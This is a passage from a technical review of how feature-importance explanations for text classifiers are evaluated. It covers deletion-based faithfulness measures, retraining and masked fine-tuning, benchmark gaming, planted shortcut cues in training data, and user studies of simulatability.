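"Not" scores better than "bad" on both measures. Selecting both words leaves nothing out and gives a perfect sufficiency score, but it gives the lowest comprehensiveness score because *f* scores "bad" alone lower than an empty review. Despite its name, comprehensiveness doesn't measure whether a selection is complete.

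For a single word, comprehensiveness is the same calculation as the deletion score, so no other method can beat leave-one-out deletion in a test that removes one word. The result also depends only on which word a method ranks first, not on the size of the scores. Deletion and Shapley values both rank "not" first, so they get the same result.

DeYoung and colleagues turn a list of scores into a selection by taking the top *k* words, where *k* is the average number that people marked in that dataset. They also average the measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and repeat the calculation with random scores for comparison. On film reviews, LIME averaged 0.19 for comprehensiveness, against 0.06 for random scores, and had a sufficiency score of 0.09, against 0.33. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where the classifier did badly, no method's comprehensiveness exceeded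 0.03. DeYoung and colleagues describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, does use the size of the scores. The tester chooses a set of changes to the text and how often each occurs. For deletions, the sum of the removed words' scores is the predicted fall in the output, and

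infidelity = average of (predicted fall − observed fall)²

Low values are good. The results for "not bad" depend on which deletions the tester includes, here with equal weight:

| Scores for "not", "bad" | Infidelity, deleting one word | Infidelity, deleting one word or both |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion: 5, 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Shapley: 2, 0 | 9 | 6 |
| LIME with unequal weights: 3, 1 | 4 | 4 |

Deletion scores are perfect in the middle column but worst in the last one, where they predict a fall of 8 when both words are deleted and the actual fall is 2. No pair of scores has a lower error in the last column than 3 and 1, and even that pair has some error. Yeh and colleagues show that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a particular choice of changes. The tester's choice of changes may therefore determine which method does best.

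### Texts with holes in them

The main objection to all these measures is that a review with missing words is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the texts the classifier was trained on. The prediction may change just because the text is unusual.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how strangely a model can behave on such texts. They used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the least important word, as estimated from gradients, for as long as the prediction stays the same. In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", although one would expect the important words to remain, and the model gave the same answer with a confidence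 of 0.91.

By the ERASER formula, the word "did" has a sufficiency score of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. The complete question has a score of 0, and lower scores are better, so "did" counts as the better explanation.

The same thing happened in classification. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Feng and colleagues shortened only the second sentence, to an average of 1.5 words. They gave crowdworkers 200 examples per task that the model had got right. For pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, the crowdworkers' accuracy fell from 76 per cent on the full sentences to 28 per cent on the shortened ones. It fell from 76 to 61 per cent for contradictions and only from 55 to 53 per cent for the remaining pairs, perhaps because people choose "neither" when they can't tell. The crowdworkers had almost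 no preference between the shortened sentences and random selections of the same length.

This does not always prove the importance scores wrong. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gives practice grounds for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest importance and was deleted first. The question then had no definite answer, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, since the low score correctly shows that it gives little weight to the team's name. A developer could learn from that score. Other faults appear only after several deletions, so scores for the full text can't reveal them. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one further deletion.

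Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to overconfidence, because ordinary training does nothing to lower a model's confidence on meaningless text. They trained their models further to spread probability across the possible answers when given shortened texts. Accuracy on normal SNLI texts stayed at 85.7 per cent, and the average length after reduction rose from 1.5 to 2.2 words. The reduced texts therefore make somewhat more sense, but are still too short to resemble normal sentences.

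### Why the strangeness matters

Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fall in accuracy on inputs with parts deleted is ambiguous, since either the lost information or the unfamiliar input could have caused it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument too weak in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reply that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because the tester replaced some words and that changed the prediction.

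Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learnt from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on the random seed and on settings that the developer chose for other reasons. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary and then computes each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Each score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask token, which no training example contained. Two training runs could therefore agree on every word in the dictionary and still give "good" quite different scores.

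The model's output for a mask token is part of its behaviour, but a user has little reason to care about it because nobody submits mask tokens for classification.

How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film-review sentences. They removed the same random words in five ways and compared how far accuracy fell. It fell relatively little when they used mask tokens or blocked attention to the removed words. Replacing word vectors with zeros, the usual baseline for Integrated Gradients on text, lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did.

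Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. This is puzzling if accuracy measures how familiar a text looks, because the filled-in texts should look the most natural. Perhaps the new words suggested a different label. If so, the comparison partly measures the information the replacements add about the label.

### Retraining after the words are gone

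Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester removes a method's highest-ranked words from both the training and test texts, then trains a new model on the edited training texts so that the gaps it meets in testing resemble those in training. If the new model does worse than one trained on texts with random gaps, the removed words carried information about the label.

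Redundant words can make this test misleading. Suppose most positive reviews contain both "superb" and "charming", and a classifier relies on "superb". An accurate scoring method ranks "superb" first. But when "superb" is deleted and the model is retrained, it can learn to use "charming" and do just as well, so the accurate scores look worthless.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with this by removing words in stages. Their method, Recursive ROAR, masks some of the top-scoring words, retrains the model, rescores the remaining words and masks more. "Charming" would then rise to the top and be masked in a later round. They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and an older type of network, and found that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. A method that did well in someone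 else's evaluation may therefore do badly on a user's own classifier.

Retraining has other costs. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, list three:

- It takes a lot of computation. Removing 10 per cent of the words at a time means about ten training runs for each scoring method, and more if the tester repeats them with several seeds.
- It leaks the correct label. If the scores were computed for the correct label, the positions of the gaps depend on that label, and the new model can learn to read it from them.
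- It tests a different model from the one that made the prediction.

The last of these seems decisive for anyone with a complaint about a particular classification. ROAR can show that "superb" carries information about the labels in a dataset, which is useful for auditing the data, but not that the classifier in use relied on "superb" in a particular review. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together and can't evaluate a single one.

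### Training the classifier to expect gaps

The alternative is to train the classifier on texts with gaps. In what Madsen, Reddy and Chandar call masked fine-tuning, half of the texts in each training batch stay intact. For each of the others, the program picks a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prepare a model for this, and the pretraining of models such as RoBERTa usually masks only 12 or 15 per cent of the tokens.

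The deletion test can then run on the classifier itself. It masks the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, computes new scores for the remaining tokens, masks another 10 per cent and continues until none are left. An explanation passes if the classifier performs worse than it does when tokens are masked at random, and the area between the two performance curves measures how faithful the explanation is.

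Masks placed by an explanation could still be unfamiliar to a classifier trained only with random ones. To check this, the researchers recorded the values inside the network for randomly masked validation texts and tested statistically whether texts masked according to an explanation produced similar values. The test can detect that a text is unfamiliar but, as they acknowledge, cannot prove that a text is familiar.

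They trained RoBERTa models in this way on 16 datasets and compared nine scoring methods. Methods that work by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient methods, but the comparison isn't neutral, because the test also works by masking words. Measuring performance also causes a problem when the classifier mislabels a text. Masking the words responsible for the wrong label can improve performance, which counts against a method that correctly identified those words.

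Hase and colleagues had used a similar training procedure, which adds copies of the texts with most words removed to each batch. Normal accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The training also changed the scores of explanation methods, sometimes enough to reverse their order. On SNLI with ordinary training, Anchors, a method that looks for words that keep the prediction from changing, had a better sufficiency score than LIME (11.9 against 20.0 percentage points, where lower is better). With the new training, LIME scored 27.1 and Anchors 31.0. A ranking of methods on an ordinary classifier may therefore reflect how the classifier reacts to damaged texts as much as it reflects the methods themselves.

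Training a classifier on reviews with gaps can also teach it to infer the missing words. Suppose that in the training data "bad" occurs only in the review "not bad", which is always positive. The masked copies then include a gap followed by "bad", still labeled positive, so the classifier should learn to call this positive. Masking "not" will then hardly change the score. The toy classifier *f*, which gives "bad" alone a score of −3, would have shown a large effect. Both results are valid, but the smaller effect partly reflects how people write reviews, as the Shapley values did when the program filled in absent words from matching reviews.

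For a classifier already in use, the repair comes too late. A company would have to train a replacement and then explain that.

### Scores that must predict an intervention

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole language model, Steerling-8B, from the start of training. The authors work at Guide Labs, which developed the model. Steerling-8B is trained to restore masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. An input token's score is the fall in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token.

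More useful for classifiers is their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance *ξ*:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ *ξ*

The model's training must also have prepared it for the interventions. The usual deletion and SHAP scores for an ordinary classifier fail this second condition, because the model was never trained to handle missing words. Gradients typically fail the first condition, because they describe tiny changes to a word's vector, while users want to know the effect of removing the word.

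This is close to the first section's definition of a testable explanation, but it allows some error. How strict it is depends on the interventions. When the intervention is masking one token, the prediction must be right, because checking it only repeats the original measurement. The condition tests the scores only when they have to predict the effects of changes the program hasn't tried. In the toy review, deletion scores overstate the effect of removing both words by 6, so they are faithful for pairs only if the tolerance is at least 6, which is wide enough to include a change of label.

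Under this definition, whoever claims that scores are faithful chooses the interventions and the tolerance, so the claim tells readers little unless the developer specifies both.

### Better marks without a better explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how to get excellent comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximise it.) They put a second program in front of the classifier to detect whether an incoming text is an original, only the words selected by an explanation, or a text with those words removed.

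The program passes original texts to the classifier as usual, so their labels and explanations stay the same. When it receives only the selected words, it reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label, and when it receives a text with those words removed, it reports 0. It can easily detect these altered texts because fragments of reviews look very different from full reviews.

These are the comprehensiveness figures for film reviews, with the top 10 per cent of tokens as the explanation:

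| Method | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Randomly chosen words scored higher with the detector than any real method did without it. The published figures for random words are identical for film reviews and the yes/no questions, so one set may be a copying error. Sufficiency improved less on film reviews because the original classifier's confidence was already 86 per cent on average when it was given only the selected words.

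The comprehensiveness figure is accurate for the new model that the classifier and detector form together, since removing the selected words does lower that model's confidence to 0. But users submit whole reviews, so they will never encounter this behaviour. This also means that figures from two different classifiers can't be compared as if they measured the quality of the explanations.

Training a model on masked texts doesn't remove every loophole. EVAL-X, which Hsia and colleagues also examined, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked texts to catch systems whose selected words merely encode the answer. Such a system might select a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that still got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

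Deletion-test results can change even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal texts, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. They added a training penalty meant to weaken stereotypes in the model. It changed neither classification performance nor the differences between demographic groups, but SHAP's sufficiency got worse with all five random seeds. Shuffling the word pairs used in the penalty, as a control, had the same effect.

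El Kacemi and colleagues read this as a decline in the faithfulness of the explanations, which may be right. Alternatively, SHAP may have described both models equally well, and the new model may react differently to a few isolated words. The sufficiency score can't distinguish these possibilities because it depends on both which words are selected and how the model responds to them.

Hase and colleagues optimised the measure directly by drawing sets of words at random, computing the measure for each and keeping the best, with a budget of about 1,000 runs. This beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. Searching for a low sufficiency score is sensible if that is what the user wants, and the result is a true statement about those words. If the score was supposed to stand for something else, the search may find a fragment like "did".

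### Why the measures rank explanations differently

Even with an honest model and familiar gaps, the measures can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an invented model that has four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which. They compare three explanations, taking the two highest-scored features as the selection:

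| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Selected | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The scores in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but they rank last on the other two measures because features 3 and 4 interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity misses this interaction because, as computed here, it doesn't test the removal of pairs.

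Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three choices within a measure: the comparison, the assessment and the aggregation. The comparison is which altered inputs the tester runs. The assessment is what counts as a good response from the model. For example, a large fall in the model's output is better under comprehensiveness, while a fall close to the predicted size is better under infidelity. The aggregation is how the tester combines the results, usually by averaging but sometimes by computing a correlation. They express eight published measures in these terms. ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

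They consider whether the measures are noisy readings of one quantity or reflect competing ideas of faithfulness, and reject both possibilities. They argue that all eight measures test whether a claim about the model's behaviour is true, but that scores and highlights can be read as several different claims, an ambiguity Jacovi and Goldberg had described. Someone has to decide which claim is intended before anyone can judge whether it is accurate.

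This seems to me the right diagnosis → see below.

### What a purpose can settle

The diagnosis applies to loan denials in the United States, where the law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Under official guidance, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing the reasons, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related entries in the credit file into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The notice sent to the applicant names the factors with the largest shares.

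This case concerns entries in a credit file rather than text, but it shows how far a purpose can narrow the choice of measure. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where the application fell short. Both aims favour a reference profile that only just qualifies. One method in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, although its published illustration uses a more favourable one.

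Scores are harder to judge when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each factor in the pair 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

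Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example, but it would give neither of two factors credit for a penalty that applies when either is bad. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose supports a particular choice of reference but doesn't settle how to treat interactions.

For text, a similar argument would start from what the reader will do with the explanation. A moderator who sees only the highlighted part of a post needs words that are enough for the label, so sufficiency is the more relevant score. The person who wrote the post wants to know what to change, so comprehensiveness is closer to what they need, though they would normally replace a word rather than delete it. In a credit file, a tester can replace a bad figure with an approved applicant's, but a word has no standard replacement, so the tester has to say which replacements count.

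## Do the scores find a cue that researchers planted?

Nobody knows beforehand which words an ordinary sentiment classifier relies on, so a tester who deletes words has to infer this from how the classifier's output changes. Some researchers have therefore built classifiers for which they know part of the answer. They add a cue to the training data, such as a made-up token that appears only in positive reviews. After training, they confirm that the classifier depends on the cue, for example by adding the token to negative reviews and checking that the labels change. They then compute importance scores and see whether the cue ranks first. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task.

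The confirmation matters because a classifier can ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly. Even if every positive review contains the made-up token, the classifier may rely on the praise instead, and a method that gives the token a low score would then be right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier test with pictures of dogs and birds. Its designers had matched the background to the animal and expected correct scores to pick out the background. But a model trained on the pictures did well with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both.

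They address this by scrambling the labels first. A program keeps each text's original label with probability *r* and flips it otherwise, then inserts the cue that goes with the resulting label. Without the cue, no classifier can expect an accuracy above *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. At *r* = 0.5, the original words carry no information about the label, so a classifier that gets 97 per cent of new texts right must be using the cue.

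### Words that a classifier ignored

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) used a model whose structure shows which words it ignored, rather than planting a cue. The first part of the model selects some words of a beer review, and the second part predicts a rating between 0 and 1 from those words alone. They trained one model each for appearance, aroma and palate.

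The selected words can still encode information about the unselected words, as with the full stops and commas in the previous section. For instance, the first part of the model might pass on only "very" whenever the review contains "very good". To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues reran the model on the selected words and kept a review only if the model selected all of them again. They also required at least one clearly relevant word, defined as one whose removal from the selection changed the rating by 0.1 or more. About 12 to 23 per cent of the reviews passed both checks, depending on the aspect.

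The table gives the error rates of three methods on these reviews, in per cent. L2X trains a separate network to pick a fixed number of informative words.

| Error | Aspect | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top word was one the model ignored | appearance | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| | aroma | 14.8 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| | palate | 2.9 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| An ignored word outranked a clearly relevant one | appearance | 24.4 | 16.8 | 28.9 |
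| | aroma | 32.1 | 13.5 | 31.6 |
| | palate | 13.9 | 9.2 | 29.8 |

In one palate review, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest. A person checking the explanation would probably have accepted "mouthfeel" as a sensible reason for a palate rating.

Some of SHAP's errors may be correct by its own definition, since exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, as they did in the decision trees. Camburu and colleagues give the example of an invented classifier that scores a text 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" gets 0.9 from the first rule, so "nice" plays no part. Yet the exact Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and only 0.12 for "very", which the rule needed.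 Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that their test is meant for methods that select the words used on one text, which LIME and SHAP do not do. L2X does select words, so it is a little surprising that it mostly did worse. They suspect this is because the number of words L2X picks has to be set in advance.

### Made-up tokens in reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted tokens that never occur in the original texts. They worked with film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9 per cent were toxic. For each collection they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word after another. They tried three cues:

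- **One token:** "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a particular third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

A program copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the cue at random positions in the copies and relabelled them to match the cue. The copies made each training set 20 per cent larger. For the two-token cues, the program also put single cue tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one strange token would not be enough to identify a copy.

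Classifiers trained this way labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new cue texts correctly. Classifiers of the same design that had never seen the cue labelled 50 per cent of them correctly, so the remaining words were no help. The cue-trained classifiers' accuracy on ordinary texts hardly fell.

The next table shows the percentage of the cue's tokens that each method ranked at the top. Only the top word counts for the single-token cue, and the top two count for the other cues. Ranges run from the worst of the three collections to the best. LIME used 3,000 damaged copies per text. Integrated Gradients explained the logit, with mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zero vectors for the LSTM.

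| Method | Classifier | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | BERT | 99 | 87–99 | 96–100 |
| | LSTM | 37–100 | 50–54 | 51–56 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 29–59 | 35–58 | 31–50 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 35–76 | 81–92 |
| Integrated Gradients | BERT | 69–99 | 50–62 | 47–71 |
| | LSTM | 99–100 | 67–95 | 80–95 |
| LIME | BERT | 98–100 | 59–88 | 71–78 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 66–85 | 66–85 |

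The plain gradient norm was clearly the best method for BERT, although critics had thought it unsuitable because it has no sign. It was a poor choice for the LSTM. A figure near 50 for a two-token cue can mean that a method ranks one token high and the other low. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader going down the LSTM's gradient-norm ranking would have needed to check 26 words on average to find both tokens of the cue in context.

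Settings that don't appear in a display of the scores mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm lowered the results to between 34 and 46 per cent. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged, had found a one-token cue only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, replacing the mask baseline with padding tokens lowered the result for ordered pairs in short reviews from 71 to 14 per cent. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

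Gradient times input may fail on BERT because BERT rescales each token's vector early in the network. The method measures how the classifier's output changes when a word's vector gets slightly longer without changing direction, and the rescaling could cancel most of that effect.

The success of the gradient norm is harder to reconcile with the earlier retraining experiments, in which it barely distinguished a trained BERT from one with random top layers. To check whether learning the cue matters, one could insert the same tokens into texts given to a classifier that never learnt it and see whether they still rank first. The main results cover only classifiers that had learnt the cue, and all of them come from a single training run.

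### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues chose a cue that readers would overlook, whereas anyone would notice a highlighted "#0". They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their classifier, an LSTM with an attention layer, labelled over 97 per cent of new reviews correctly.

Articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and were the only words connected with the label. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. These received 12.0 per cent of the attention, the irrelevant articles in the first half received 12.6 per cent, and the words that weren't articles received 75.4 per cent. When the articles in the first half matched the label instead,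 almost all the attention in one run went to the relevant articles, but this did not happen in other runs.

This may be partly because an LSTM mixes information between neighbouring words before the attention layer. The classifier can then get information about "the" from the next word's vector. In that case, the result would not show a fault in the classifier, but it would still be a mistake to read its attention weights as word importance.

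Zhou and colleagues' other tests on text covered only classifiers with built-in word selection. Almost all the words these classifiers selected were articles, but in the harder version some of those articles were irrelevant. The researchers tested gradients, LIME and SHAP on bird photographs. SHAP did best, but only 69 per cent of its total score fell on the altered region, which covered 40 per cent of the image on average.

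In the tests on photographs, the scores also revealed a watermark more easily than its absence, even though the absence was equally good evidence for the other class. The same problem can arise with text, where a classifier might call a review positive because it doesn't contain "refund". A display that colours only the words present can't show that.

### Language models since 2025

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue, actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 25,000 reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. About 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name.

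The planted names were enough to change the classifier's predictions. Replacing the original names with the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent, and replacing them with the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. When 1 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier mislabelled every review that named the actor linked to the opposite sentiment.

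Eshuijs and colleagues then scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the planted name and once with a random one, and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of name. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME on one measure and beat it on another. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from one position to another. The new method finds the heads that push the output towards a label and traces their contribution back to the tokens they read. Switching off these heads reduced the average accuracy loss from the wrong actor from 30 points to 6, so the method had located parts of the network that carried the cue. However, the researchers designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes these names, which gives it an advantage. The comparison also covers only the scores of the names,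 so it does not test whether a method would pick out the planted name from the rest of the review. That name can score higher than a random name and still rank below ten other words.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, put a token that matched the label at the start of 80 per cent of the training texts for two small language models. The token's share of the gradient-times-input scores peaked around the third of five passes through the data. But Dhayalkar reports no test of whether adding or swapping the token changes the predicted label. That leaves the scores as the main evidence that the models used the token, so the experiment can't also show that the scores are right.

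Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, also tested whether scores reflect the absence of a cue. They either added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, then scored features that a second program had extracted from GPT-2's internal vectors, rather than scoring words. The methods ranked a feature changed by an insertion above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. For deletions the figure was 52 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The expected answers were themselves unreliable, since the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction in only 70 per cent of insertions and 77 per cent of deletions. Methods could also agree well with one another but poorly with the measured effects, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

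Work on larger models also relies on the deletion tests of the previous section. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks tokens to evaluate attributions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six language models. These measures don't check whether the scores find a known cue. The planted-cue results for BERT and GPT-2 may not hold for models of that size, since the LSTM and BERT needed different methods.

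### Planted cues and natural ones

A made-up token that always determines the label is about the easiest cue for a method to find. Bastings and colleagues chose their two-token cues because real cues often have several parts. Sentiment classifiers, for example, learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in the text of a review, and "3" by itself isn't negative. Some methods did much worse even on these slightly more realistic cues. For the LSTM on full film reviews, gradient times input fell from 100 per cent on the single token to 35 per cent on the token in context. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* describes a similar drop on Llama. Several existing methods did well when the answer depended on one short span of text, but all of them did much worse on film reviews, where many words express the sentiment.

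Natural cues are also imperfect. Eshuijs and colleagues found that an actor's name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when it appeared in 0.1 per cent of the training reviews and had the matching label only 80 per cent of the time. Imperfect cues are harder to use in a test because the correct scores are no longer certain. Suppose the scrambling keeps 80 per cent of the original labels. A classifier with perfect accuracy must use the cue, but it may use the original words too. If the standard is Shapley values of the classifier's accuracy, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the cue a correct share of at least 1.5 − *r*, where *r* is the fraction of labels kept. Here, that means any share from 70 to 100 per cent could be correct. A test with a realistic cue can therefore catch only large errors.

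Some cues are not found in any single word. For example, a classifier that compares two sentences may rely on how many words they share.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before using it to explain the real classifier. The developer trains a copy of the classifier that must use a known cue, then checks that the method highlights that cue. This seems well worth the effort, because the results above depend so much on the network and the settings. But the test only covers cues like the one the developer thought of.

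### A suspected cue and an unknown one

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on an actor's name can test this without importance scores by swapping the name in a few hundred reviews. The researchers in these experiments used such swaps or insertions to establish what the classifier relied on, and judged the scores against the results. Scores would be most useful for finding a cue that nobody has thought of.

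In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that case on images only. They trained classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as defective if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into the class associated with that cue, and as normal if it moved less than 10 per cent.

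The researchers compared heat maps using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. On hand X-rays that showed the tag, the defective classifier's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag, depending on the method, so the methods could confirm a visible cue. But the maps for normal classifiers, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could easily have mistaken a sound classifier for a defective one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

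To imitate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues explained images without the tag and compared the maps for defective and normal classifiers. They conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone. Their results are less clear, because the maps did differ. For three of the four methods, the index was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. However, a developer usually has no normal classifier to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag can't point to the tag. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been warned about the cue did not reliably reject the defective classifiers with any type of explanation. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues.

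Text has the same difficulty, because a word can only get a high score in a text that contains it. If a planted name occurs in 0.3 per cent of reviews, a developer who reads the highlights of 100 random reviews has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing it, however good the scoring method is. The word "Posting", which LIME exposed in the classifier for posts about atheism, was much easier to find because it was common and looked out of place.

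If the developer scored every available review and listed the words that most often rank first, the list would reveal rare names. The developer would still have to recognise the actor's name as a problem among hundreds of ordinary words, and a well-liked actor's name looks like a good reason for a positive label.

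## Do highlighted words help people predict or correct a classifier?

Researchers usually test what people have learnt from an explanation by asking them to predict the model's outputs. A model is simulatable if people can do this, and in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks for measuring it. In forward simulation, people see a text and predict the classifier's label. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text with its label and predict the label of an edited version. The second task is close to what someone whose post was flagged wants to know, which is whether different wording would have passed.

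People can do well at both tasks without using the highlighted words. A LIME display can include the predicted probability, which reveals the answer if the display explains the same text that people have to label. If the classifier is usually right, people can also score well by labelling the text themselves.

### Predicting the next label

Hase and Bansal (2020) closed these loopholes in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by explaining one set of texts and testing people on another, and by balancing texts the classifier had labelled correctly against texts it had got wrong. They also required people to answer for every text, whereas an earlier study of rule explanations had let them skip some.

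The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's labels and predicted its labels for 16 or 32 new ones. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted labels for the new ones again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted labels for edited texts, first without and then with an explanation of the original text. One classifier judged sentences from film reviews, and another used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

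The table combines both tests and shows the change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, with 95 per cent margins of error. Before seeing explanations, people predicted 62.7 per cent of the labels correctly for text and 70.7 per cent for tabular data.

| Explanation | Film-review sentences | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors (words that keep the label from changing) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
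| Prototype (the most similar known case) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
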